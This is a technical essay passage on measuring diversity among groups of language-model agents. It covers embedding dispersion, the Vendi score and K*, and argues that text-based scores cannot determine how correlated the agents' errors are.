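Many questions developers give groups of agents have numerical answers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings preserve numbers well enough to identify the correct answer. They built 1,000 financial questions, each with two candidate answers that differ only in a number. One question asks who owns over 15% of a company, and the candidates are "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". An embedding model passes if it places the question closer to the correct answer than to the wrong one.

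Thirteen embedding models averaged 54% accuracy across eighteen ways of writing the numbers, where guessing would give 50%. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, and smaller models of an older type averaged 51%. Accuracy fell as whole numbers got longer, from 56% for one digit to 50% for four. The best single result was 74%, from NV-Embed-v2 on numbers such as 0.8. Deng and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to training that rewards similarity between whole sentences or paragraphs without accounting for small details.

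This test requires more than dispersion does. The model has to encode that 20 is more than 15 and 5 is less, while dispersion only needs the embeddings of "20%" and "5%" to differ. Two answers could be far apart and still be equally close to the question. So the results show that embeddings represent quantities badly, but not that answers with different numbers lie close together.

In Cao's study of negation, human raters gave a similarity of 0.96 to one pair of sentences, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Cao then negated the first sentence and measured cosine similarity with nine embedding models. It ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for the two agreeing sentences and from 0.93 to 0.97 for the first sentence and its negation. Eight models placed the negation closer, and the ninth gave a tie. If each pair came from two agents, dispersion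 would be as high as 0.18 for the agents that agree and at most 0.07 for the agents that contradict each other.

That example is worse than average. Cao used software to negate the first sentence of every pair in a large collection, then checked whether the sentence was closer to its negation or to its partner. The partner was closer in 77% of cases, averaged over the models, when raters had judged the pair very similar (0.8 to 1). The negation was closer in 52% of cases when they had judged the pair roughly similar (0.6 to 0.8), and in 99% when the pair was unrelated. Agents that reach one conclusion by different routes are probably less alike than near-paraphrases, so 77% is likely too high for them. But an agent that reaches the opposite conclusion usually reasons differently too, rather than writing the same text with "not" added, and this moves the embeddings further apart.

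Length makes the problem worse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence stating that more funding "may be available" for a scholarship programme. Changing this to "may very well be available" lowered the cosine similarity with the original to 0.96, while changing it to "may not be available" lowered it only to 0.98. The harmless edit therefore moved the embedding further than the one that reversed the meaning. The example covers only one sentence and one embedding model, but agents' responses are often several hundred words long, and the conclusion may take up only a few of them.

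The embedding of a long response may leave out its conclusion. Some embedding models accept only about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and software may discard the rest, including an answer that comes last. Rivera Soto and colleagues instead split long texts into chunks, embedded each one and averaged the results. This keeps the conclusion but dilutes it, since it affects only one of the averaged vectors. When they compared the two methods on tests of authorship in several languages, the choice of method changed which model performed best.

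Embeddings contain some information about negation, even when cosine similarity gives it little weight. Cao calculated how much each entry of the vector contributes, on average, to making a sentence more similar to its paraphrase than to its negation. Giving more weight to the entries with the largest contributions significantly improved the separation of negated from equivalent sentences, without retraining the model. In the simplified model above, this enlarges C relative to the other parts. Ordinary dispersion uses the original weights. Cao recommends the new weights only for tasks where negation matters, because search and topic grouping need the original balance.

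### How well dispersion detects varied content

Dispersion still has some use as a measure of content. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, it was one of the embedding-based scores that matched GPT-4o's ratings better than self-BLEU, though much of that advantage came from the deliberately spoiled sets. On sensible sentences alone, dispersion agreed with GPT-4o on 72% to 74% of pairs, slightly less often than self-BLEU for one of the three models that wrote the sentences and more often for the other two. On a further task, describing how two concepts are related, dispersion agreed with GPT-4o 67% of the time, compared with 60% for self-BLEU.

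In the same study, average dispersion fell by 18% when one sentence in each set of four was a paraphrase of another, and by 35%, from 0.27 to 0.18, when two were paraphrases of a third. If paraphrases had identical embeddings and the other distances stayed the same, the falls would be 17% and 50%, because one or three of the six pairs would have a distance of zero. Dispersion therefore detected repeated content fairly well, while distinct-4 hardly changed.

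The main weakness of embedding dispersion in Zhang and colleagues' tests was that it rose for nonsense, reaching an average of 0.42 when they asked for grammatical sentences that made no sense. An agent that misreads the question or goes off topic could likewise raise a group's score without adding anything useful to a vote.

These results are the best case for dispersion, and they fit the way embedding models learn. The sentences in a varied set described different scenes, so they differed in gist. Agents' answers to the same mathematics problem may differ only in the last line, and Zhang and colleagues had no such sets.

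### How results depend on the model and the measure

A dispersion score can't be interpreted without knowing which embedding model produced it, and any threshold for "diverse enough" applies to only one model. In Cao's data, sentence pairs that people judged unrelated mostly had cosine similarities between 0.2 and 0.8. With the E5 family of models, the same pairs had similarities between 0.6 and 1. Two unrelated sentences could therefore have a dispersion of 0.3 with E5, while two fairly similar ones could have the same score with another model.

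Changing the model can also change which of two collections looks more diverse. Su and colleagues tested their 21 measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying one component of diversity at a time: variety (the number of topics), balance (how evenly the sentences are spread over the topics), or disparity (how different the topics are from one another). For each component, they built five increasingly diverse collections and used rank correlation to check whether each measure ordered them correctly.

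Mean pairwise distance ranked the collections poorly on both variety and balance when computed with the embedding model MiniLM. It did reasonably well on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and well on balance but poorly on variety with a model from the E5 family. None of the measures tracked topic diversity when the embedding model was trained on style.

Other measures were more accurate with the same MiniLM embeddings. The best was graph entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network. Its rank correlation with the true order averaged 0.88 over the three components. Chamfer distance, the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, reached 0.82, and the Vendi score 0.77. The correlation for mean pairwise distance was only about half as high on Wikipedia sentences as on artificial data, and Su and colleagues advise against using this measure.

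That advice may be too strong for small groups of agents. With k equally common topics, about 1 − 1/k of all pairs involve two different topics. This share is 0.90 for ten topics and 0.98 for fifty, so mean pairwise distance can rise only slightly across the range that Su and colleagues tested, and chance differences between topics can hide the rise. A handful of agents usually reaches one or two conclusions, and going from one to two has a much larger effect because the share of pairs that disagree rises from zero to about one half. The benchmark also used single sentences, and Su and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for longer texts.

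Nearest-neighbour distance can understate how much agents differ. If ten agents form five pairs, with identical embeddings within each pair, every agent's nearest neighbour is at distance zero, so the score is zero even though the group might contain five different answers.

Su and colleagues recommend checking that an embedding model is sensitive to the kind of diversity being measured. For agents, a developer could create two sets of variants from one typical response. In the first set, a language model rewrites the response in several styles but keeps the answer the same. In the second, only the answer changes. If the first set has higher dispersion, the embedding model is more sensitive to style than to answers on that task, and a higher score after adding persona prompts is weak evidence that the agents have begun to disagree.

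## How the Vendi score depends on its similarity measure

Embedding dispersion reduces a group of responses to one average, so six responses that all differ can get the same score as six that split five to one. The Vendi score starts from the same pairwise similarities but returns a count between 1 and the number of responses. A score of 2 means that the responses are as diverse as two items with nothing in common. The count depends entirely on how the developer measures similarity, so a score of 2 need not mean two different answers or two independent agents.

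*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) adapts a measure that ecologists use to count species, the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. Four equally common species count as four, but if one of them makes up nearly the whole population, the count is close to one. Friedman and Dieng replaced the species with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two items, so nobody has to sort the items into types first.

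### From similarities to a count

The calculation for n responses has five steps.

1. Compute the similarity of every pair and arrange the results in an n × n matrix, K. Each response has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the diagonal is all ones.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the divided matrix. (Multiplying a matrix by certain vectors only stretches or shrinks them, and the eigenvalues are the factors by which it does so.)
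4. Compute the entropy H = −(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ), counting any zero eigenvalue as zero.
5. The Vendi score is exp(H).

The eigenvalues sum to 1, so they can serve as the species' shares, provided none of them is negative. Cosine similarity meets this condition, but some other similarity measures do not.

If five responses all have the same similarity s to one another, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector of K/5 with eigenvalue (1 + 4s)/5. The other four eigenvalues are all (1 − s)/5, with independent eigenvectors such as (1, −1, 0, 0, 0). Roughly, the first eigenvalue reflects what the five responses share, and the other four reflect how they differ. At s = 0.8, the first eigenvalue is 0.84 and the other four are 0.04 each. The entropy is 0.146 + 0.515 = 0.661, so the score is exp(0.661), or about 1.94. At s = 0.5, the score is about 3.41.

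When every pair of responses has the same similarity s, the Vendi score gives no information beyond dispersion, because both depend only on s and the number of responses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) computes both from one cosine matrix, so it treats agreement between them as expected rather than as independent confirmation.

The Vendi score and dispersion can differ when similarities are uneven. For the three groups of six agents that all have a dispersion of 0.12, the Vendi score is 1.63 if every pair has a similarity of 0.88, 1.38 for two sets of three identical embeddings, and 1.35 for five identical embeddings and one outlier. The score is clearly higher for the even spread, but nearly the same for a three-three split and a five-one split. The Vendi score's advantage over dispersion can be considerable in larger collections. Friedman and Dieng scored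 2,500 molecules from each of eight generators. One generator had among the highest average dissimilarities but the lowest Vendi score, 251 compared with at least 475 for the rest, because it had produced many exact duplicates.

### The order of the score and K*

Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended the score to a family with a parameter q, called the order:

(λ₁^q + … + λₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

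The original score is the limit as q approaches 1. Order 2 is one divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and order infinity is one divided by the largest eigenvalue. The score falls, or at best stays the same, as the order rises. For five equally similar responses, the values are:

| Similarity s | Largest eigenvalue | Each of the other four | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
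| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.41 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Low orders give more weight to small eigenvalues, which can come from rare items. In one of Pasarkar and Dieng's examples, a collection contains four kinds of coloured shape, one of them rare. The order-1 score is about 3, while orders below 1 give scores closer to 4. But small eigenvalues can also come from slight variation among items of the same kind. A developer who lowers the order to detect a lone dissenting agent will also give more weight to differences in wording among agents that agree.

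Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, use the order-1 score for groups of agents under the name K*, the "effective channel count". They embed each agent's output, compute the cosine similarities, divide the matrix by the sum of its diagonal (which is n), and define

K* = 2^(−(λ₁ log₂ λ₁ + … + λₙ log₂ λₙ)).

The base of the logarithm does not change the Vendi score, because the score is that same base raised to the power of the entropy. An entropy of 0.661 in natural logarithms is 0.954 in base 2, and both exp(0.661) and 2^0.954 round to 1.94. K* is the Vendi score with a cosine kernel.

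The new name suggests that the score measures more than semantic diversity. In Yang and colleagues' theory, a channel is an independent source of information about the correct answer, and K is the number of channels. If each channel reveals any given piece of the evidence with probability α, then after K channels the expected uncertainty about the answer is at most (1 − α)^K times its initial value. K depends on the unknown answer, so they use K* in its place. The theorem is about K, and experiments must test whether K* follows it. Their own results come from both agents that share a base model and mixtures of models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that K* measures semantic diversity, not diversity of task-relevant information, and that it depends on the embedding model.

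They also expect K* to be about 1 when four agents use the same algebraic approach with small differences in wording. That requires the similarity between responses to be very high. Even if every pair has a similarity of 0.95, five responses give a K* of 1.25, and at 0.8 they give nearly 2.

### One set of responses, several counts

The Vendi score of five texts with the same message can be almost 5 if the kernel compares word sequences. Friedman and Dieng tested this kind of kernel on sets of five captions, each written by a different person for the same photograph. They counted the sequences of one to four words in each caption and averaged the cosine similarities of the counts. The captions scored 4.88 out of 5 on average, though some of them probably mentioned different details.

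A developer who cares about conclusions can instead use a kernel that is 1 when two responses give the same final answer and 0 when they don't. Pasarkar and Dieng prove that the non-zero eigenvalues are then the fractions of responses that give each answer. If five responses all give the same answer, the only non-zero eigenvalue is 1, so the score is exactly 1 however the responses are worded. If they split 3–2, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is about 1.96. *Vendi Information Gain* (Nguyen and Dieng, 2025) calls the logarithm of the score the Vendi entropy. With this kernel, it equals the Shannon entropy of the vote shares.

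So a score of about 1.95 could come from five agents that all agree, if the kernel is cosine similarity and their texts have a similarity of 0.8, or from five agents that split three to two, if the kernel compares answers. The bat-and-ball replies show that the kernel can also reverse a comparison. Here the word-sequence kernel averages the similarities for one-word and two-word sequences:

| | Word-sequence kernel | Same-answer kernel |
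|---|---|---|
| Set A, one answer in three wordings | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Set B, three answers in one wording | 2.02 | 3.00 |

Embeddings avoid some problems of word counts. Friedman and Dieng scored Amazon reviews grouped by star rating. Five-star reviews were the most diverse group with the word-sequence kernel and the least diverse with an embedding model, perhaps because the model places texts with the same strong sentiment close together. The embedding seems to have captured the reviewers' verdict, but it may not capture the final number in a mathematical solution as well, since that number is a small part of the text and sentiment can run through a whole review.

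Embeddings can also make the Vendi score rank sentence pairs in the wrong order. In the polar bear example from Cao's study of negation, the two sentences that agree can count as up to 1.35 items, while the two that contradict each other count as at most 1.16.

Developers can change the Vendi score without changing the embeddings. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) compares cosine similarity with the Gaussian kernel, which converts the distance d between two embeddings into a similarity of exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where the developer chooses the width σ. Five embeddings of length one, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 between each pair, score 1.85 if σ is 1 and 4.89 if σ is 0.3.

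Another adjustment removes what the responses have in common. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) embeds each question together with a response, then subtracts the average embedding for that question before computing cosine similarities. This reduces the effect of the shared topic but can also magnify trivial differences. If n embeddings are equally similar to one another and the developer subtracts their average, every pair of the resulting vectors has a cosine similarity of −1/(n − 1), regardless of the original similarity, and the score is n − 1. Five near-copies with a similarity of 0.99 would therefore count as four items, the same as five responses with a similarity of 0.5.

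Comparisons between systems depend less on the kernel than the scores themselves do, at least when the kernels are similar. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recomputed the Vendi scores of one model's research ideas with five embedding models, and its main conclusions about which methods performed best held. All five were general-purpose text embeddings, so switching between them was a much smaller change than switching from comparing texts to comparing answers. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* compares systems only under the same embedding model, because the absolute score depends on it.

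A larger change of kernel can also affect shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) scored groups of five models with two kernels, one based on meaning and the other on how well the models' texts compress together. Only selection with the compression kernel reduced convergence on the same wrong answer.

The same-answer kernel is difficult to apply because software has to recognise "ten cents", "10¢" and "$0.10" as one answer. If a language model judges each pair separately, it may match the first response with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. The resulting matrix has a negative eigenvalue, (1 − √2)/3, so the entropy is undefined. Sorting the responses into groups before building the matrix avoids this. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information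 Conveyance* (2026) uses a judge model's comparisons to group equivalent outputs, and reports the entropy over those groups alongside a Vendi score based on embeddings. Even a perfect same-answer kernel gives five agents that agree a score of 1, whether their answer is right or wrong.

### Scoring a handful of responses

The usual Vendi score, which is order 1, rises with the number of responses even if every pair stays equally similar. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, five responses score 1.94, ten score 2.38 and twenty score 2.85. The order-2 scores rise less, from 1.40 to 1.48 to 1.52. So a developer who adds agents and sees the order-1 score go up can't conclude that the new agents are more varied than the old ones.

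This affects a variant of K* that Yang and colleagues compute separately for agents with right answers and agents with wrong answers. Suppose six of eight agents are right, and every pair of responses has a similarity of 0.9. The six right responses have a K* of 1.52, and the two wrong ones have a K* of 1.22. When most agents are right, their reasoning will tend to look more diverse than that of the wrong agents simply because there are more responses in the set.

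Ospanov and Farnia studied how many samples are needed to estimate the diversity of everything a generator might produce. For order 1 with cosine similarity, their guarantee requires roughly as many samples as an embedding has entries. For order 2, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, whatever the kernel. Five responses are too few for a reliable estimate at order 1. The score describes those five responses exactly, but the same agents might get a noticeably different score on another run.

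Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, multiply the Vendi score by the average quality of the items, so a varied set of poor items no longer scores well. They interpret the product as the effective number of high-quality items. For agents, the obvious measure of quality is correctness, which requires an answer key. The product can also mislead in a small group. Suppose three agents give the same right answer and two others give different wrong answers. With the same-answer kernel, the Vendi score is 2.59 and the average quality is 0.6, so the weighted score is 1.55. The score is above 1, even though the group has only one distinct right answer, because the wrong answers add diversity.

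### The resemblance to the effective number of votes

The order-2 score has a simple formula when all similarities are equal. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of K/n equals the sum of its squared entries. K has n ones on the diagonal and n(n − 1) other entries, all equal to s, so the sum is

(n + n(n − 1)s²)/n² = (1 + (n − 1)s²)/n.

The order-2 score is one divided by this:

n / (1 + (n − 1)s²).

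For n agents with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The Vendi score of order 2 has the same formula with s² in place of ρ. At order infinity, the largest eigenvalue is (1 + (n − 1)s)/n if s is not negative, so the score is n/(1 + (n − 1)s), with s itself in place of ρ.

A Vendi score can measure something close to an effective number of votes if its kernel is the error correlation (φ). Kohli calculated an order-infinity Vendi score of this kind, without using the name, to check the result for nine judges. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of pairwise error correlations was 4.17, which gives 9/4.17 = 2.16 votes, close to the 2.18 from the average correlation. To compute the correlations, Kohli needed reference answers for 1,000 items, which were the majority labels from 100 human annotators, but did not use the wording of the judges' responses.

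When the matrix contains cosine similarities, the same arithmetic gives a number that looks like a count of votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product labels for online shops. Their average error correlation was 0.36, so they amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. Because 0.6² is 0.36, any 21 texts whose pairwise cosine similarities are all 0.6 also have an order-2 Vendi score of about 2.6, regardless of which texts contain errors.

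Independent errors give an error correlation ρ of zero, but responses to the same question rarely have a cosine similarity of zero. If agents tend to err on different questions, ρ is negative and the effective number of votes can exceed the number of agents, whereas a Vendi score cannot exceed the number of responses. For example, five agents with a ρ of −0.1 have 8.3 effective votes.

If five agents answer with the same sentence and change only the number, each pair of answers might have a similarity of 0.97, which gives a Vendi score of 1.16. The agents still have five effective votes if their errors are independent. Five agents that always fail on the same questions but share no words in their answers would score 5 with a word-sequence kernel, even though they have only one effective vote.

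## Why a text score cannot determine error correlation

A better embedding model or kernel cannot turn any score computed from text alone into a count of independent votes.

A text score is calculated from the responses alone, without an answer key, so the same responses always get the same score, whichever answers are correct. The error correlation φ is calculated from right-or-wrong records, which depend only on each response's conclusion and the answer key. A developer can therefore rewrite the responses extensively without changing φ, provided the conclusions stay the same. Small edits that change the conclusions can also change φ a great deal.

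### New wording, same records

Suppose two agents have answered 1,000 questions, and another model rephrases every response but keeps its final answer. This doesn't change which answers are correct, so the four counts in the two-by-two table and φ stay the same, but the text scores can change a lot. For example, if the two agents originally returned identical texts, φ was 1 and distinct-2 was at most 0.5 on every question. Thorough rephrasing could bring distinct-2 close to 1 without changing φ.

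Light rephrasing can change the measured distance between texts more than a real difference in reasoning does. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, had people judge whether pairs of correct solutions to competition mathematics problems used the same approach. They then made small changes to the solutions, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. After these changes, solutions with the same approach were farther apart than the original solutions with different approaches, both in a distance based on short sequences of text and in the cosine distance between embeddings. Every solution in the study was correct, so the distances varied without any difference in correctness.

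Lee and colleagues also found that solutions to the same problem share a lot of text even when their approaches differ, because most restate the conditions and set up the problem in the same way. The median word overlap was 61%, and both distances separated approaches less well on problems with more overlap.

Several of the scores could still usually distinguish sets of solutions with one approach from sets with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three. Even a perfect count of approaches would not be a count of independent errors, because two approaches can fail on the same questions. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) therefore scores wording, arithmetic steps and final answers separately. In its example, two responses to a word problem use different wording but the same calculation, while a third differs in both and gets the wrong answer.

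### Same wording, new records

Changing the one-word final answer in a 200-word response replaces only one word and at most two of the 199 two-word sequences. Embedding dispersion may also change very little, because many embedding models respond weakly to a changed number.

These small edits can change φ across its whole range. Suppose two agents each answer four yes-or-no questions in 200 words and get two right. The first agent gets questions 1 and 2 right. The table shows three possible sets of correct answers for the second agent.

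| Second agent's record | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the same two | right | right | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| Right on one of the same two | right | wrong | right | wrong | 0 |
| Right on the other two | wrong | wrong | right | right | −1 |

In the first row, both agents are right on two questions and both are wrong on two, so φ = (2 × 2 − 0 × 0)/√(2 × 2 × 2 × 2) = 1. In the second row, each cell of the two-by-two table contains one question, so φ = (1 × 1 − 1 × 1)/4 = 0. In the third row, each agent is right on the two questions the other gets wrong, so φ = (0 × 0 − 2 × 2)/4 = −1.

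Swapping "yes" and "no" at the end of four of the second agent's responses turns the first row into the last. This changes only four of the 1,600 words that the two agents wrote, and it changes distinct-2 on any one question by at most 2/398, or about 0.005. But a developer who treats disagreement between the agents as a warning would catch none of the first agent's mistakes in the first row, one in the second and both in the third.

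Four questions are far too few to estimate φ, but repeating the same pattern over 4,000 questions gives the same three values. The example is also artificial because real agents usually give reasons that fit their answers, so a different answer tends to come with different reasoning. This affects how often differences in text fail to match differences in errors, but such mismatches are still possible.

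The agents' accuracies do limit φ. It can reach 1 only if they are equally accurate, and −1 only if exactly one of them is right on every question. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relation for two models that judge false claims, and it holds for any right-or-wrong records. If the agents have error rates e₁ and e₂, then

double fault = e₁e₂ + φ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

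The double fault, which is the share of questions both agents get wrong, can't exceed the smaller of their error rates. For example, if two agents have error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of questions, but the actual share could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. The correlation between their errors, φ, could therefore range from −0.08 to 0.69, depending on which questions each agent misses.

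### What agreement leaves open

A developer could ignore the wording, extract each agent's conclusion and record which agents agree. This removes the problem of rephrasing, but it still doesn't determine φ, because agents that agree may all be right or all be wrong.

Suppose two agents agree on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and each is right on 10 of the other 20. Each row below uses the same responses but a different answer key.

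| Both right | Both wrong | Accuracy of each agent | φ | Double fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 90% | −0.11 | 0 |
| 70 | 10 | 80% | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 40 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 70 | 20% | 0.38 | 0.70 |

If the developer also knows how accurate each agent is, perhaps from an earlier benchmark, only one row fits. So for yes-or-no questions, agreement and accuracy together determine φ. With more than two possible answers they do not, because agents can disagree and both be wrong. For example, suppose two agents answer four multiple-choice questions. Both choose A on the first two, and on the last two the first agent chooses B and the second chooses C. If the correct answers are A, A, D and D, both agents are right on the same two questions, and φ is 1. If the correct answers are A, D, B and C, each agent is again right on two questions, but φ is 0. The responses are identical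 in both cases, so any text score is identical too.

Logic can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about pairs of opposed claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both claims, they share an error. But if both models accept only the false claim, neither contradicts itself, and their agreement looks the same as agreement on the true claim. In one of the paper's examples, two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true one as well. Checking for contradictions therefore finds six of the shared errors and misses the other four.

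Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels, the models' verdicts can only place the rate of shared error between two limits. The lower limit is the share of pairs in which both models accept both claims. The upper limit is the share in which they accept at least one claim in common. If both models accepted both claims in 6 of 100 pairs, and at least one claim in common in 90, the rate of shared error could be anywhere from 6% to 90%. The lower limit is least useful for consistent models, which rarely contradict themselves by accepting both claims.

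*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a similar result for judges that give numerical scores. A developer cannot use the scores and the disagreement among them to identify an error that all the judges share, unless the developer has an outside check on quality or makes further assumptions.

Some methods make such assumptions. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimates how reliable each model is from agreement alone. It assumes that a model that misses the right answer is equally likely to give any of the other candidate answers. If so, wrong answers seldom coincide, and agreement is good evidence of correctness. The assumption would fail on the bat-and-ball puzzle, where most wrong answers were ten cents. Gorbett and colleagues note that estimators of this kind typically assume errors are independent given the correct answer, and that they break down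 when models share errors. A developer who uses one to check for shared errors has already largely assumed that there are none.

The level of agreement needed to trust an answer depends on how widely the wrong answers spread. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that if the most popular wrong answer never takes more than 1/L of all the wrong responses, agreement above 1/L guarantees that the leading answer is right. If L is 3, for example, agreement above one third is enough. But on questions where the leading answer was wrong, the median L was only between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which puts the typical threshold between 67% and 75%. Measuring L also required knowing the correct answers.

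### Determining and predicting

A text score might still predict error correlation without determining it. Many useful statistics, including φ, have this limitation. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that the error correlations between all pairs in a group do not determine how often all its members fail together.

Two groups of three agents can have the same pairwise error correlations but very different majority-vote accuracy. Suppose each agent is right half the time and every pair has a φ of 0. If either exactly one agent is wrong or all three are, with the four possible patterns equally common, a majority vote is right 75% of the time. If either no agent is wrong or exactly two are, again with four equally common patterns, the vote is right only 25% of the time. Chen's data contain a milder form of this problem. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2%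 of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%. Developers still have good reason to measure φ, because groups with a lower φ often do better.

A text score can predict φ in the same loose way only if something affects both the text and the errors. Switching to a different model can affect both, because training shapes a model's vocabulary and formatting habits as well as its knowledge and misconceptions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two responses from the same model and at 0.59 between responses from two different models. By the formula for effective votes, thirty responses from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent estimates. Thirty models with a correlation of 0.59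 would be equivalent to only about 1.65.

A text score could pick up some shared error by recognising closely related models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and such models may well write alike. The estimation study found no clear difference between models of the same family and others, so a text score may detect little shared error this way on some tasks. Much of the shared error also remained after a change of model. The study lists similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes, though an audit suggested that mistakes in the key were not the main one. A misleading question, for example, can cause errors in two models even if they write very differently.

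A tone instruction may change a response's wording but not its answer. If a developer tells one agent to be terse and another to be cheerful, their responses will differ in length and vocabulary, but both agents still have the base model's knowledge and misconceptions. If the model tends to answer ten cents, it may do so in either tone. An instruction to write an equation and check the total would also change the wording, but it might change the answer too. The tone and equation instructions could raise a text score by the same amount.

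A relationship between text dispersion and error correlation (φ) found by comparing models may not hold when only the prompts vary. Suppose that, across pairs of models, φ is 0.7 when dispersion is 0.1 and 0.4 when dispersion is 0.3. A developer runs five agents on one model and adds persona prompts, which raise dispersion from 0.1 to 0.3. From the comparison of models, the developer would expect φ to fall to 0.4 and the group to be worth 1.9 independent votes. If the personas changed only the tone, φ is still 0.7 and the group is worth 1.3.

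Some evidence suggests that error correlation does not depend much on the prompt. Kohli's panel of nine judges was worth between about 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes under three versions of the prompt and two temperatures. But Kohli changed the prompt for the whole panel rather than giving each judge its own. Testing whether separate personas change more than tone requires agents that share a base model.

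### How ability can create or hide a link

Differences in ability can make a text score look like a measure of independence. Weaker agents make more mistakes, and they may also write more erratically, for example by drifting off topic or ignoring the requested format. Erratic text can score as diverse, as Zhang and colleagues' spoiled sentences did. A developer who compares groups of agents might then find that text diversity correlates with some measure of errors only because both reflect how capable the agents are.

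Whether greater text diversity goes with more or less shared error can depend on how the developer measures shared error. Suppose two weak agents are each right half the time and err independently, so their φ is 0 and their double fault is 0.25. Two strong agents are each right 90% of the time and have a φ of 0.5, so by the formula above their double fault is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. If the weak agents also produce more varied text, greater text diversity goes with a lower error correlation but a higher rate of shared failure, and a developer who chose the pair with the more varied text would get the weaker agents. This pattern is plausible among real models, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models.

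Measures based on the answers have the same problem. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives the arithmetic for two observers whose errors are independent. If each is right 95% of the time, their right-or-wrong records match on 90.5% of items, because 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If each is right about 72% of the time, the records match on only 60%. The more accurate pair's records match far more often, even though neither pair shares more errors than chance predicts. Kim found that even a diversity measure computed from the errors themselves can be nearly equivalent to a measure of accuracy.

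Differences in ability can also reverse the link between error correlation and the gain from voting. In Chen's groups of models that were not matched on accuracy, the gain tended to rise with error correlation, the opposite of what theory predicts, while in matched groups it tended to fall. Neither trend was statistically significant once Chen allowed for the same models appearing in many groups, so this is only weak evidence of a reversal.

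Question difficulty may have a similar effect, since a hard question can both scatter the answers and make more of them wrong. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) distinguishes the spread of a group's predictions from the independence of its errors. It cites forecasting data from Reia and Fontanari in which a wider spread of estimates went with a larger collective error.

Tieman and Markou's study shows most clearly how such adjustments can make the link between a text score and shared errors look moderate or negligible. They compared 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts, then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, beyond what chance predicts. Their compression-based diversity score had an average rank correlation of −0.27 with shared wrong answers before any adjustment. The correlation was −0.05 after they controlled for the gap in accuracy between the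 two models, and −0.15 after they also controlled for the pair's average accuracy and used ranks for both.

Tieman and Markou's results for embedding distance show how differences between individual models can hide a link between text distance and shared errors. With both accuracy controls, the correlation between embedding distance and shared wrong answers was between −0.02 and −0.11, depending on the embedding model. They then subtracted each model's typical distance from all the others, which reflects its length and style, and its typical rate of shared wrong answers, which mostly follows its accuracy. This left only what was specific to each pair, and the correlation strengthened to between −0.17 and −0.22. Without this subtraction, a model with an unusual style that shares many wrong answers with every other model can obscure the link, even if it shares the most errors with the models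 it most resembles.

The adjusted correlation is still small, and the adjustments require knowing each model's accuracy. A developer therefore needs questions with known answers to test whether a text score predicts shared errors or just picks out weaker agents.

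## Agents that share one base model

The easiest way to make agents differ is to keep one base model and vary the persona prompts or the sampling temperature. The best evidence for using an embedding score to judge groups of agents comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared accuracy with K*, the Vendi score of the agents' embedded responses. Groups with a higher K* tended to be more accurate. But the groups differed in several ways at once, and the link looks much weaker when only the personas vary.

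### Four levels of diversity

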